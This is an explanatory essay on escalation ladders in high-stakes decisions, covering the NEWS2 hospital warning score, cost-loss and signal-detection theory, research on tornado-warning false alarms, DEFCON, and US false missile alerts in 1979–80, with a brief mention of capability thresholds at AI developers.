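# Escalation ladders in high-stakes decisions and AI oversight: how they work and what they are for

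## What an escalation ladder is and what it is for

An escalation ladder is a set of steps that an organisation sets out before trouble starts. For each step, the plan specifies what observation triggers it, what action follows, who decides and how much time is allowed. Hospitals, air defence commands, airlines, nuclear power stations, stock exchanges and bank supervisors all use such ladders. Since 2023, AI developers have published comparable plans for models that might become dangerously capable. The lower steps are usually minor, such as checking again or checking more often, while the upper ones can be as drastic as shutting down a reactor or closing a market.

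A complete ladder has eight parts. Somebody watches a signal, such as a radar return, a share index or a patient's pulse. The trigger is the value of that signal at which a case moves to a given step, called a rung. Each rung has an action, a decision-maker and a time limit. Notification is the duty to tell people beyond those already dealing with the case. The stand-down rule sets when the case moves back down.

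### The parts on a hospital ward

The National Early Warning Score, used in British hospitals, is an escalation ladder small enough to show in full. The Royal College of Physicians, which sets standards of medical practice, launched it in 2012 and issued the current version, NEWS2, in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). NHS England now requires acute hospitals and ambulance services in England to use it, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

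The signal is a number based on six measurements that a nurse takes: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the healthy range, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. Suppose a patient is fully alert (0 points) and breathes 23 times a minute (2), with an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen (1), a blood pressure of 98 (2), a pulse of 95 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). No single reading is extreme, but the total is 7, which puts the patient on the top rung.

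The score bands, checks and callers in the table below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017). The time limits come from the College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) and apply when the score is new for that patient.

| Score | Checks on the patient | Who gets the call, and what they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Nobody; routine monitoring continues | None |
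| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse, who must assess the patient and decides whether to check more often or call for help | None given |
| 3 on any one measurement | At least hourly | The patient's medical team, who review and decide whether to escalate | None given |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | The medical team at once, plus an urgent assessment by someone competent with acutely ill patients | Assessment within 60 minutes |
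| 7 or more | Continuous | The medical team at once, at specialist registrar level or above, plus an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills | Assessment within 30 minutes; senior review within 60 if the patient does not improve |

The time limits came more than two years after the chart. In 2017 the college used words such as "urgent" and "immediately" and left each hospital to decide how quickly to respond. The later guidance also made the monitoring requirement less clear, because it calls for checks every 30 minutes at first for a patient who scores 7 or more, while the chart requires continuous monitoring.

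The calls themselves notify people, and staff also record when they escalated, who came and how soon. The rule for standing down is looser. When the score falls, the patient moves to a band with fewer checks, and the Royal College of Physicians expects staff to judge from the trend over time when less intensive care will do. The chart doesn't require a set number of low scores in a row. There is a separate way to lower the level of response for patients whose usual condition looks like an emergency. For example, someone with chronic lung disease may score points for low oxygen every day, so a competent clinician can set a different threshold for that person, which staff then review daily.

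### What the parts are for

The most obvious purpose is to save time in a crisis. A nurse alone at night does not have to work out whether a score of 7 is serious or whom to phone, because a committee decided that years earlier. The trigger, the action, the time limit and the rules for missing evidence all serve this purpose. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff assume that it is until someone confirms otherwise. If staff have the equipment but cannot get a reading, the Royal College of Physicians wants an immediate response, because the failure may itself be a symptom.

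A ladder has rungs so that the response can match the evidence. With a single alarm, staff would have to choose between ignoring mild signs and sending the critical care team to every patient with a raised temperature. Higher score bands do indicate greater danger. The Royal College of Physicians cites an audit of 2,003 patients with sepsis in British emergency departments, in which 5.5% of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6. Workload also shaped the bands, because the college wanted a score that would catch deterioration early without overwhelming the staff who respond. This is a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which has its own body of theory. The college estimates that in a typical large hospital, about a fifth of all sets of observations score 5 or more, and about a tenth score 7 or more.

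A graded response depends on the signal that triggers it, and Covid-19 exposed a weakness in NEWS2. The score adds the same 2 points whether a patient needs a little extra oxygen or a lot, so a patient could deteriorate fast while the score hardly changed. The Royal College of Physicians, on its page *The National Early Warning Score*, therefore told staff to treat any increase in a Covid patient's need for oxygen as a trigger, whatever the total score.

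Naming a decision-maker settles who may act. NEWS2 specifies the decision-maker by competence and seniority, and the Royal College of Physicians asks hospitals to keep suitable responders on the rota around the clock and to give these calls priority over their other duties. The rules for disagreeing with the score are lopsided, I think deliberately.

A nurse who is worried about a patient can escalate alone, whatever the patient's score. A nurse who thinks the score overstates how ill the patient is has to consult a more senior colleague before deciding not to escalate, and whoever decides not to act should record the reasons in the notes.

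That asymmetry is also meant to make people act when they would rather wait. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites rates of failure to escalate between 10% and 50%. For *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, a researcher asked nurses who used a different chart why they had recorded no escalation on its lower rungs. Thirteen had chosen not to escalate, six had not known that they should, and fifteen had escalated but forgotten to record it. On the upper rungs, staff almost always followed the protocol, though in two cases nurses waited briefly to see whether the patient would recover.

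Not all of this is needless delay. The thirteen nurses gave reasons, and *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* cautions that some patients who were never escalated may already have been receiving the most treatment that was appropriate for them. Still, time limits and written reasons make someone responsible for the decision to wait.

The remaining purpose is to tell outsiders what is going on, through notifications and the label on each rung. An ambulance crew can radio ahead that a patient scores 7, and the receiving hospital knows roughly what to expect. Before 2012 this was often impossible because hospitals used different scoring systems, so the same number could mean different things at different hospitals. On a ward the outsiders are other clinicians, while in a reactor accident or a bank failure they include the public, who may have to leave home or may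 decide to withdraw their savings.

NEWS2 is widely used, but the evidence that it saves lives is uncertain. Scott and colleagues pooled eleven studies and found lower odds of in-hospital death where staff used the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94), but they rated the certainty of that evidence as low. Seventeen of the twenty studies in their review compared a hospital before and after adoption, with no control group. Any escalation ladder is also hard to evaluate if staff respond differently to the same score, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a bad result came from a poor trigger or a poor response.

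### Triggers that compel and triggers that permit

Some triggers require people to act, and others only allow them to. NEWS2 combines the two by requiring staff to assess the patient while leaving most treatment decisions to their judgement. At a score of 1 to 4, the nurse "must assess the patient" and then "decides whether" to do more. At 7, an emergency assessment is compulsory, but the team need only "consider" moving the patient to intensive care.

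It is sensible to require a bedside visit but leave a transfer to judgment, because an unnecessary visit takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, whereas an unnecessary transfer takes an intensive care bed from someone else. Requiring an action makes sense when it uses few resources and is easy to reverse, or when delay would do so much harm that acting is worthwhile even if a false alarm wastes a lot. What is required can also change. In 2017, a score of 5 or more meant that staff should provide care somewhere with monitoring facilities. Under the 2020 guidance, they should consider moving the patient to such a place.

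A trigger that permits action without requiring it does little to counter the wish to wait. It can settle who has the authority to act, but that person can still choose to do nothing.

### Halts, alert levels, scales and thresholds

Four other terms turn up wherever people discuss ladders, and they are not interchangeable.

A severity scale ranks how bad an event is or was, but it need not prescribe any action. For example, nobody has a particular duty merely because an earthquake measures 6. Before the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), many British hospitals had early warning scores, but the Royal College of Physicians found that the speed and scale of the response were often poorly defined, or that staff did not keep to them. NEWS turned the scale into a ladder by attaching deadlines to the scores and making particular people responsible for calling for help.

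An alert level is a rung that someone declares during an event to set what people must do. Declaring it is a separate step, which can happen late. People can wait for the facts before rating an event on a scale, but they have to declare an alert level while the facts are still uncertain, so the rating and the alert level can differ for the same event without either being wrong.

An automatic halt stops the activity when the trigger is met, without anyone making a further decision. Stock exchanges call their automatic halts circuit breakers. This kind of rung is the fastest and the hardest to argue with, which is useful when people would hesitate but harmful if the signal is false. NEWS2 has no automatic halt. Software can calculate the score and send the alert, but a person still decides on the treatment.

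In AI, a capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Tests of what a model could do can show that it has reached the threshold before anyone is harmed, whereas a severity scale ranks events that have already happened. Whether a threshold works as an escalation ladder depends on the ladder's other parts, above all on who decides that a model has crossed the threshold and what they must then do.

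### Kahn's ladder is something else

The phrase has an older, better-known meaning in nuclear strategy. In *On Escalation* (1965, reissued by Routledge in 2010), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out 44 rungs between a disagreement among states and all-out nuclear war. According to the magazine Prospect, rung 4 is "Confrontation of Wills", rung 12 is "Large Conventional War", and nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", about a third of the way up the ladder.

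Kahn was describing two adversaries who raise the stakes against each other, which he called a "competition in risk-taking" in *The Concept of Escalation* (1970). Either side could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match the effort, so each holds back mainly for fear of the other's reaction. A patient's infection does not react this way to a nurse's phone call. Higher rungs on a hospital chart also bring more protection, rather than more danger as on Kahn's ladder.

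Kahn also did not fix any steps in advance. In his account, leaders face a new choice at every rung. He described the ladder as a convenient list of options, in a passage reproduced by the Hudson Institute, with many paths between a small crisis and a total war, none of them inevitable. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) likewise notes that he did not intend a rigid template. But Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that the ladder was "too neat" and could mislead people who saw it without Kahn's explanations.

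Kahn thought that de-escalation usually requires the other side's cooperation, but a hospital can apply its stand-down rule by itself. When the danger is another state, the same action can fit both meanings of an escalation ladder. A government that puts its bombers on alert after a radar warning may be following its own protective ladder, while its adversary sees a move up Kahn's.

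## When an alarm is worth raising: the theory since the 1950s

Anyone who writes an escalation ladder has to pick a value for each trigger, and some alarms will be wrong whatever the value. If the Royal College of Physicians had started its urgent band at 4 instead of 5, nurses would have caught some patients earlier and called doctors to many others who were in no danger. Weather forecasters and radar engineers each worked out a general rule for choosing this value, and the two rules are the same.

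### Four outcomes

An alarm sounds or stays silent, and the danger is real or it isn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, set them out for tornado warnings in the United States:

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | All clear |

This table gives two percentages with similar names. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false. The false alarm rate, as engineers use the term, is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. When danger is rare, a system can have a tiny false alarm rate and still have a very high false alarm ratio. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms and that about seven in ten tornadoes get a warning. Calculating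 the false alarm rate would also require a count of every storm that forecasters watched and rightly let pass.

A lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce both, forecasters need better instruments or better methods. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 the false alarm ratio for tornadoes has fallen, and so has the share of tornadoes that forecasters catch. A higher threshold would produce both changes, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters had raised theirs while their skill had stayed the same.

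### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have had a rule for setting the threshold since the 1920s. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's shepherd boy. Let C be what it costs the villagers to run up the hill, L the value of the sheep they lose if there is a wolf and nobody comes, and p the probability that there is a wolf. If the villagers stay at home, they lose L with probability p, so their expected cost is p × L. If they go, they pay C whether or not there is a wolf. Going is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

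p > C / L

Roulston and Smith put rough prices on the villagers' response and the sheep they could lose. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60 between them, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. Responding costs a tenth as much as losing the sheep, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if his estimates are perfectly reliable, as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. A well-set threshold can therefore produce a high false alarm ratio when responding is cheap compared with the loss.

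L has to be the loss that the action would avoid, which can be less than the total loss. If the villagers can save only half of the sheep, the threshold doubles to 20%. C has to include any harm the response causes.

### The detection threshold

To apply the cost-loss rule, a radar operator must first turn a blip on a screen into a probability. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, studied the operator's problem in abstract form. An observer receives a voltage that varies over a fixed interval and has to decide whether it is pure noise or contains a signal. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Psychologists there, including David Green and John Swets, extended the theory to human perception, especially of sound (Acoustics Today, 2021). Green and Swets's 1966 textbook became the standard account.

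The theory compares two explanations of whatever the observer has seen, which we can call x. Let f(x | danger) be how likely x is when the danger is real, and f(x | harmless) how likely it is when there is none. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly x points to danger. The observer should raise the alarm when

f(x | danger) / f(x | harmless) > [(1 − b) / b] × [F / M]

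Here b is the base rate, the share of cases in which the danger is real. F is how much worse a false alarm is than an all clear, and M is how much worse a miss is than a hit.

For the shepherd boy, F is the $60 the villagers waste on a false alarm. M is $540, because a miss costs $600 in sheep while a hit still costs $60 in lost work. If a wolf is present on one night in 1,000, the right-hand side is 999 × 60/540, or 111, so the boy should shout only at a noise that is at least 111 times as likely with a wolf on the hill as without one. A noise exactly 111 times as likely raises the probability of a wolf from 0.1% to 10%, the same as the cost-loss threshold.

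The longer formula is useful because it separates the strength of the evidence, the rarity of the danger and the stakes. If wolves became ten times rarer, the boy would need evidence about ten times as strong before shouting, even though the sheep were worth the same.

### One alarm and two

People tend to forget the base rate when they hear that a detector is very accurate. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a real danger, and a detector catches 99% of real dangers but gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. The table shows the results when 100,000 cases go through this detector and every case that sets it off goes through a second, independent detector that is equally accurate.

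| | Real dangers | Harmless cases | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two alarms | 98 | 10 | 91% |

After one alarm, the odds are still ten to one that nothing is wrong. The detector rarely flags a harmless case, but there are so many harmless cases that false alarms outnumber the real dangers. A second alarm reverses the odds, because only 1% of false alarms are followed by another.

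This is the argument for putting a cheap rung below an expensive one. Suppose the full response costs 100 units and an unanswered danger costs 500, so the response is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 20%. With no detector and no response, the 100 real dangers cost 50,000 units. Responding in full to every alarm costs about 110,300, more than twice the cost of doing nothing. If each alarm instead leads to a 1-unit check with the second detector, and only a second alarm leads to the full response, the total is about 12,900. That total includes the cost of the one extra danger missed in every 100,000 cases because a second alarm is required.

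The same arithmetic also shows when to stand down. If the second detector stays silent, the chance of danger returns to exactly 1 in 1,000, because the detector's silence is as strong a sign of safety as its alarm is of danger. Staff can then return the case to routine watching, but they have no reason to treat it as safer than any other.

These figures assume that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of the first detector's false alarms comes from a fault that also fools the second, such as a bad cable that feeds both. About 109 harmless cases then set off both detectors instead of 10, and the chance that a double alarm is real drops from 91% to 47%. If every false alarm has a shared cause, the second check adds nothing and the chance stays at 9%. Asking a colleague to look at the same screen often adds nothing for the same reason, which is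 why missile-warning crews want confirmation from a different type of sensor.

The other weak point is the base rate, which nobody can measure well for events that have hardly ever happened. If the danger is real in 1 case in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its probability after two independent alarms is still only about 9%. A designer who is unsure of the base rate by a factor of 100 therefore can't tell whether two alarms make the danger almost certain or are probably mistaken.

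### Waiting, and steps that cannot be undone

A second check takes time, and some harms grow in the meantime. In the example, acting at once wastes a response in 999 of 1,098 cases, while waiting for a check lets the harm grow in the other 99. If the check uses no resources and is never wrong, waiting is better as long as the extra harm in a real case is less than about ten times the loss from a needless response. A fire brigade sends an engine before anyone has confirmed the fire, because the extra damage from a few minutes' delay can easily exceed that threshold and the engine can turn round if the alarm is false.

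It also matters that an engine can turn round. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when the value of preserving it is still unknown. To take invented figures, suppose that a dam would bring in 60, and that the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Preserving the valley is worth 50 on average, so someone who had to make a permanent choice now would build. Now suppose that everyone will learn the valley's true value next year. Someone who waits can keep the valley if it proves to be worth 100 and build the dam if not, which is worth 80 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than building now, minus the benefit lost by going a year without the dam.

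Economists call this extra amount the quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It exists only if people are uncertain, the action cannot be undone and they will learn something by waiting. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the person in the example cares only about averages.

For an escalation ladder, the argument can favour acting or holding back, depending on what cannot be undone. If a pollutant may destroy a lake for good, stopping the discharge now keeps both options open, since the factory can resume discharging later. If the response is irreversible, such as slaughtering a herd that may be infected, the argument favours a quarantine and another test. The OECD points out that spending on prevention can be irreversible too, as when it buys equipment with only one use. Where both the harm and the response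 are permanent, neither choice is the cautious one, and the decision has to depend on the estimates of p, C and L.

### The risks of precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) turned this difficulty into a general objection. In its strong form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and requires regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely. Sunstein calls the principle "literally paralyzing" because, applied consistently, it would forbid every available choice, since regulating creates risks and so does doing nothing. An evacuation, for instance, can kill frail people who would have survived at home.

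Even a warning that does no physical harm takes up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Forecasters at the time warned whole counties, so many of those people lived well away from the storm. Warning a smaller area lowers C without making forecasters less likely to raise the alarm.

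Sunstein himself grants that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, and that the precautionary principle could serve as a kind of regulatory insurance. This is the cost-loss rule with a very large L. The rule also withstands his main objection, because C includes the harm from acting, which the rule weighs against the harm from not acting. The objection does defeat any ladder designed by counting only one of these harms.

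It also explains why a rule that favours action suits some rungs better than others. The lopsided rule for nurses who disagree with a NEWS2 score is mildly precautionary, which suits a bedside visit. A similar presumption in favour of closing a hospital would need much better evidence.

### Whether false alarms wear out a warning

The calculations so far assume that people respond to every alarm, but Aesop's villagers stopped coming after two or three false ones. Roulston and Smith asked how forecasters should set the threshold if the public behaves like the villagers. In their simplest model, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common. The share of people who respond equals the threshold t, so everybody responds if forecasters warn only when they are certain, and nobody does if they warn all the time. When responding costs almost nothing, the loss that warnings prevent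 is proportional to t × (1 − t²), which is greatest at about 58%. If everybody always responded, the best threshold would be close to zero.

The UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it. Their fuller model shows less benefit for rare events. If the public has little patience and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts and there are hardly any of those. The reduction is large, in some cases over 50%, when confident forecasts are common and people are only moderately impatient. Roulston and Smith did not know how impatient people are, and researchers have disagreed about it since.

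In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. They reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of the subjects responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, while the other 10% responded to all of them or to none. Psychologists call responding in proportion to an alarm's reliability probability matching, and it can be very harmful. If one shout in ten was true and the villagers therefore answered only one in ten, they would leave the flock undefended against nine wolves out of ten.

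The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is a study of tornado casualties, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornadoes that struck different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Longer notice of a tornado affected casualties about as much as fewer false alarms did, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse. They had no data on how people responded to warnings, so the link from false alarms to ignored warnings to deaths is an inference.

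Trainor and colleagues tried to fill that gap by interviewing 804 people by telephone within a month of 17 tornado events between 2008 and 2010. They estimated that where a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, people's odds of doing anything to protect themselves were about 18% lower. Yet most people underestimated how common false alarms were. About 65% put their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, in areas where more than half of warnings were usually false, and people's beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did. It seems unlikely that people would lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Only about 11% of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

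Lim and colleagues then found no such effect. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur, and matched the answers to the actual false alarm ratio in each county. That ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked about the next warning after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it, and 38% said they would second-guess it.

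A small sample doesn't explain this null result. If the effect that Trainor and colleagues measured held across the whole range, the odds of acting would be more than 80% lower in a county where every alarm was false than in one with no false alarms. The margins of error in the later surveys allow a drop of about half at most. The methods differ enough that either study could be misleading. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of what they had done in a past tornado, and people may remember responding better than they did. About 30% of their respondents also lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which leaves less variation to learn from.

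Older work mostly agrees with Lim and colleagues. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found people did not respond less after false alarms. Both sides can cite a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington, who tested responses to winter weather forecasts. PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, presents the university's work as the first evidence that false alarms make people ignore weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment because reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both readings can be right if false alarms make people somewhat less likely to comply, but a modest reduction in false alarms does little to reverse this.

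The laboratory and tornado-county results may differ because of how often people hear an alarm and what else they are doing. Students at a busy console had to interrupt their task for each alarm. Counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and when no tornado came, people mostly felt relieved and grateful. If that explanation is right, false alarms should do more damage among operators who watch a screen every day, including staff on the lower rungs of an escalation ladder, than among the public.

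A 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, summarised by Lim and colleagues, found that missed tornadoes as well as false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. An agency that raises its warning threshold to protect its reputation may therefore damage it by missing more events. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a warning to issue it, whereas American forecasters had moved in the opposite direction.

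Agencies can limit the damage from false alarms without moving the warning threshold. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) says that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time, but that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. In the telephone survey by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning without good cause. The National Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public that a warning had been false, or why, so people had to guess which kind they had heard.

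Forecasters can also publish the probability and let people apply their own cost-loss ratio. Someone in a mobile home and someone with a cellar have different reasons to take shelter at a 20% probability, but a yes-or-no warning has to suit them both. Ugarov (2023) estimates that adding probabilities to tornado warnings would reduce deaths. People would probably spend more time sheltering in total but lose less by it overall, because more of the sheltering would be done by those who lose little by it.

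## Nuclear attack warning, 1959 to 2018

The crews who watch for nuclear missiles have half an hour at most to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Missing an attack could leave a country's bombers and leaders on the ground when the warheads land, and responding to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The United States developed two escalation ladders. The first, the defence condition, or DEFCON, sets how ready the armed forces are over days or weeks. The second is a series of telephone conferences to decide within minutes whether an attack has begun.

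### Defence conditions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, introduced DEFCON in November 1959 to give commands around the world a common scale of readiness. It has five levels, and lower numbers are more urgent. DEFCON 5 is normal readiness. At DEFCON 4, forces gather more intelligence and tighten security. DEFCON 3 is above-normal readiness, 2 is just short of the maximum, and 1 is the maximum, for a war that has begun or is about to. Each command has its own, mostly secret list of measures for each level. The Joint Chiefs set the level on the authority of the president and the defence secretary, and different commands can be at different levels.

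Leaders change DEFCON by judging the political situation, with no time limit, rather than in response to an instrument reading. Standing down takes another decision. In October 1962, as President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, most American forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its bombers in the air and sent others to civilian airports. General Lauris Norstad, who commanded American forces in Europe, kept their level unchanged because he was afraid of provoking Moscow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, but SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 well into November.

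The alert of October 1973 was partly a message to the Soviet Union. Egypt and Israel were at war, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written that he might send troops to the region unilaterally. Henry Kissinger and other advisers, meeting at night without President Nixon, put American forces worldwide at DEFCON 3 and expected Soviet leaders to notice. The Soviet troops never came, though it is unclear how much the alert contributed to that, and the United States began lowering the alert level within days.

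### Three conferences

The faster ladder starts with sensors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how it worked. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then track the missile itself. The two methods rely on different physics, so each independently checks the other.

The data went to four command posts. North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and a reserve centre in Maryland got most of their data from NORAD and some directly from the satellites and one type of radar. When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, the four posts began a telephone conference. The table shows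 the three kinds of conference and the senators' count of each from January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Who joins | What it is for | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Deciding whether a detection could threaten North America | 3,850, of which 147 were about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Working out what the threat is and starting to protect forces | 4 |
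| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Responding to an attack | None, then or earlier |

In a missile display conference, NORAD's command director calls the sensor sites while the Pentagon brings the other posts onto the line, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. The director then tells everyone whether the launch is a threat. Conferences were frequent because the sensors, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, also picked up other sources of heat. Crews also held conferences when someone moved or adjusted a sensor. None of the 3,850 conferences concerned a real attack, so the base rate of attacks was too low to measure.

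Some protective steps began before anyone had finished checking a warning. At the first sign of missiles, SAC's duty controller could order bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained why to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC kept some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on the warning system to give them time to take off. It therefore had to raise their readiness on any warning, "however unlikely". At a threat assessment conference, the flying command posts also prepared to leave. Crews could switch their engines off again, and only senior civilian and military leaders could send the bombers on to attack.

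An alarm on 3 October 1979 showed how little evidence officials could have on the middle rung. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, described it to Brzezinski in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979). The Pentagon had telephoned Odom at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules then required the duty officer to start a further call, codenamed NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

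Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He could have put the president on the line at once, but he thought the data were too uncertain for anyone to decide confidently.

### Test data and a faulty chip

Five weeks later, on 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Brown described the incident to Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor data did not match the display, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. The radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally and detected nothing. The officers judged the warning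 false in less than six minutes, so nobody convened the missile attack conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes.

By then, some of the protective steps had gone ahead. NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him (Burr, 2012, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*).

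Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted as well. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. The New York Times, as quoted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, reported a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. A full alert seems unlikely because, although Brown wanted to reassure the president, he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, on a point that Carter could easily check.

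The best-known story about that day is also doubtful. Burr quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning and reports 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from calling Carter when Odom calls again to say that the other warning systems show nothing. Burr dates the story to 9 November, but the hour and the rising count fit an alarm in June 1980 at least as well.

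NORAD had been testing software on the same computer that ran its live display. It had asked for a separate one, but there was no money. Investigators then tried unsuccessfully for months to reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), could not say whether a person or the computer had caused it.

The next series of alarms came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the timings. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June it showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. Within two minutes SAC ordered its crews to start their engines, although NORAD said it could see no launches. The display cleared, and the crews switched the engines off but stayed in their aircraft. Six minutes after the first warning SAC's display again showed 2,020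 missiles, and six minutes after that the Pentagon's showed 200. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. His screen then showed 220 more missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that by this point all four posts were convinced that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things. The duty officer nevertheless moved up to a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In response, Pacific Command's flying command post prepared to leave, as the procedure required. It took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The plan had no good way to stand down if the duty officer had to escalate to call off an alarm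 that nobody believed. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, despite a software change that should have caught it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The Pentagon called a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, NORAD said it had no confidence in the data, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. That appears to be a mistake, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, says that the alarm stayed below that level.

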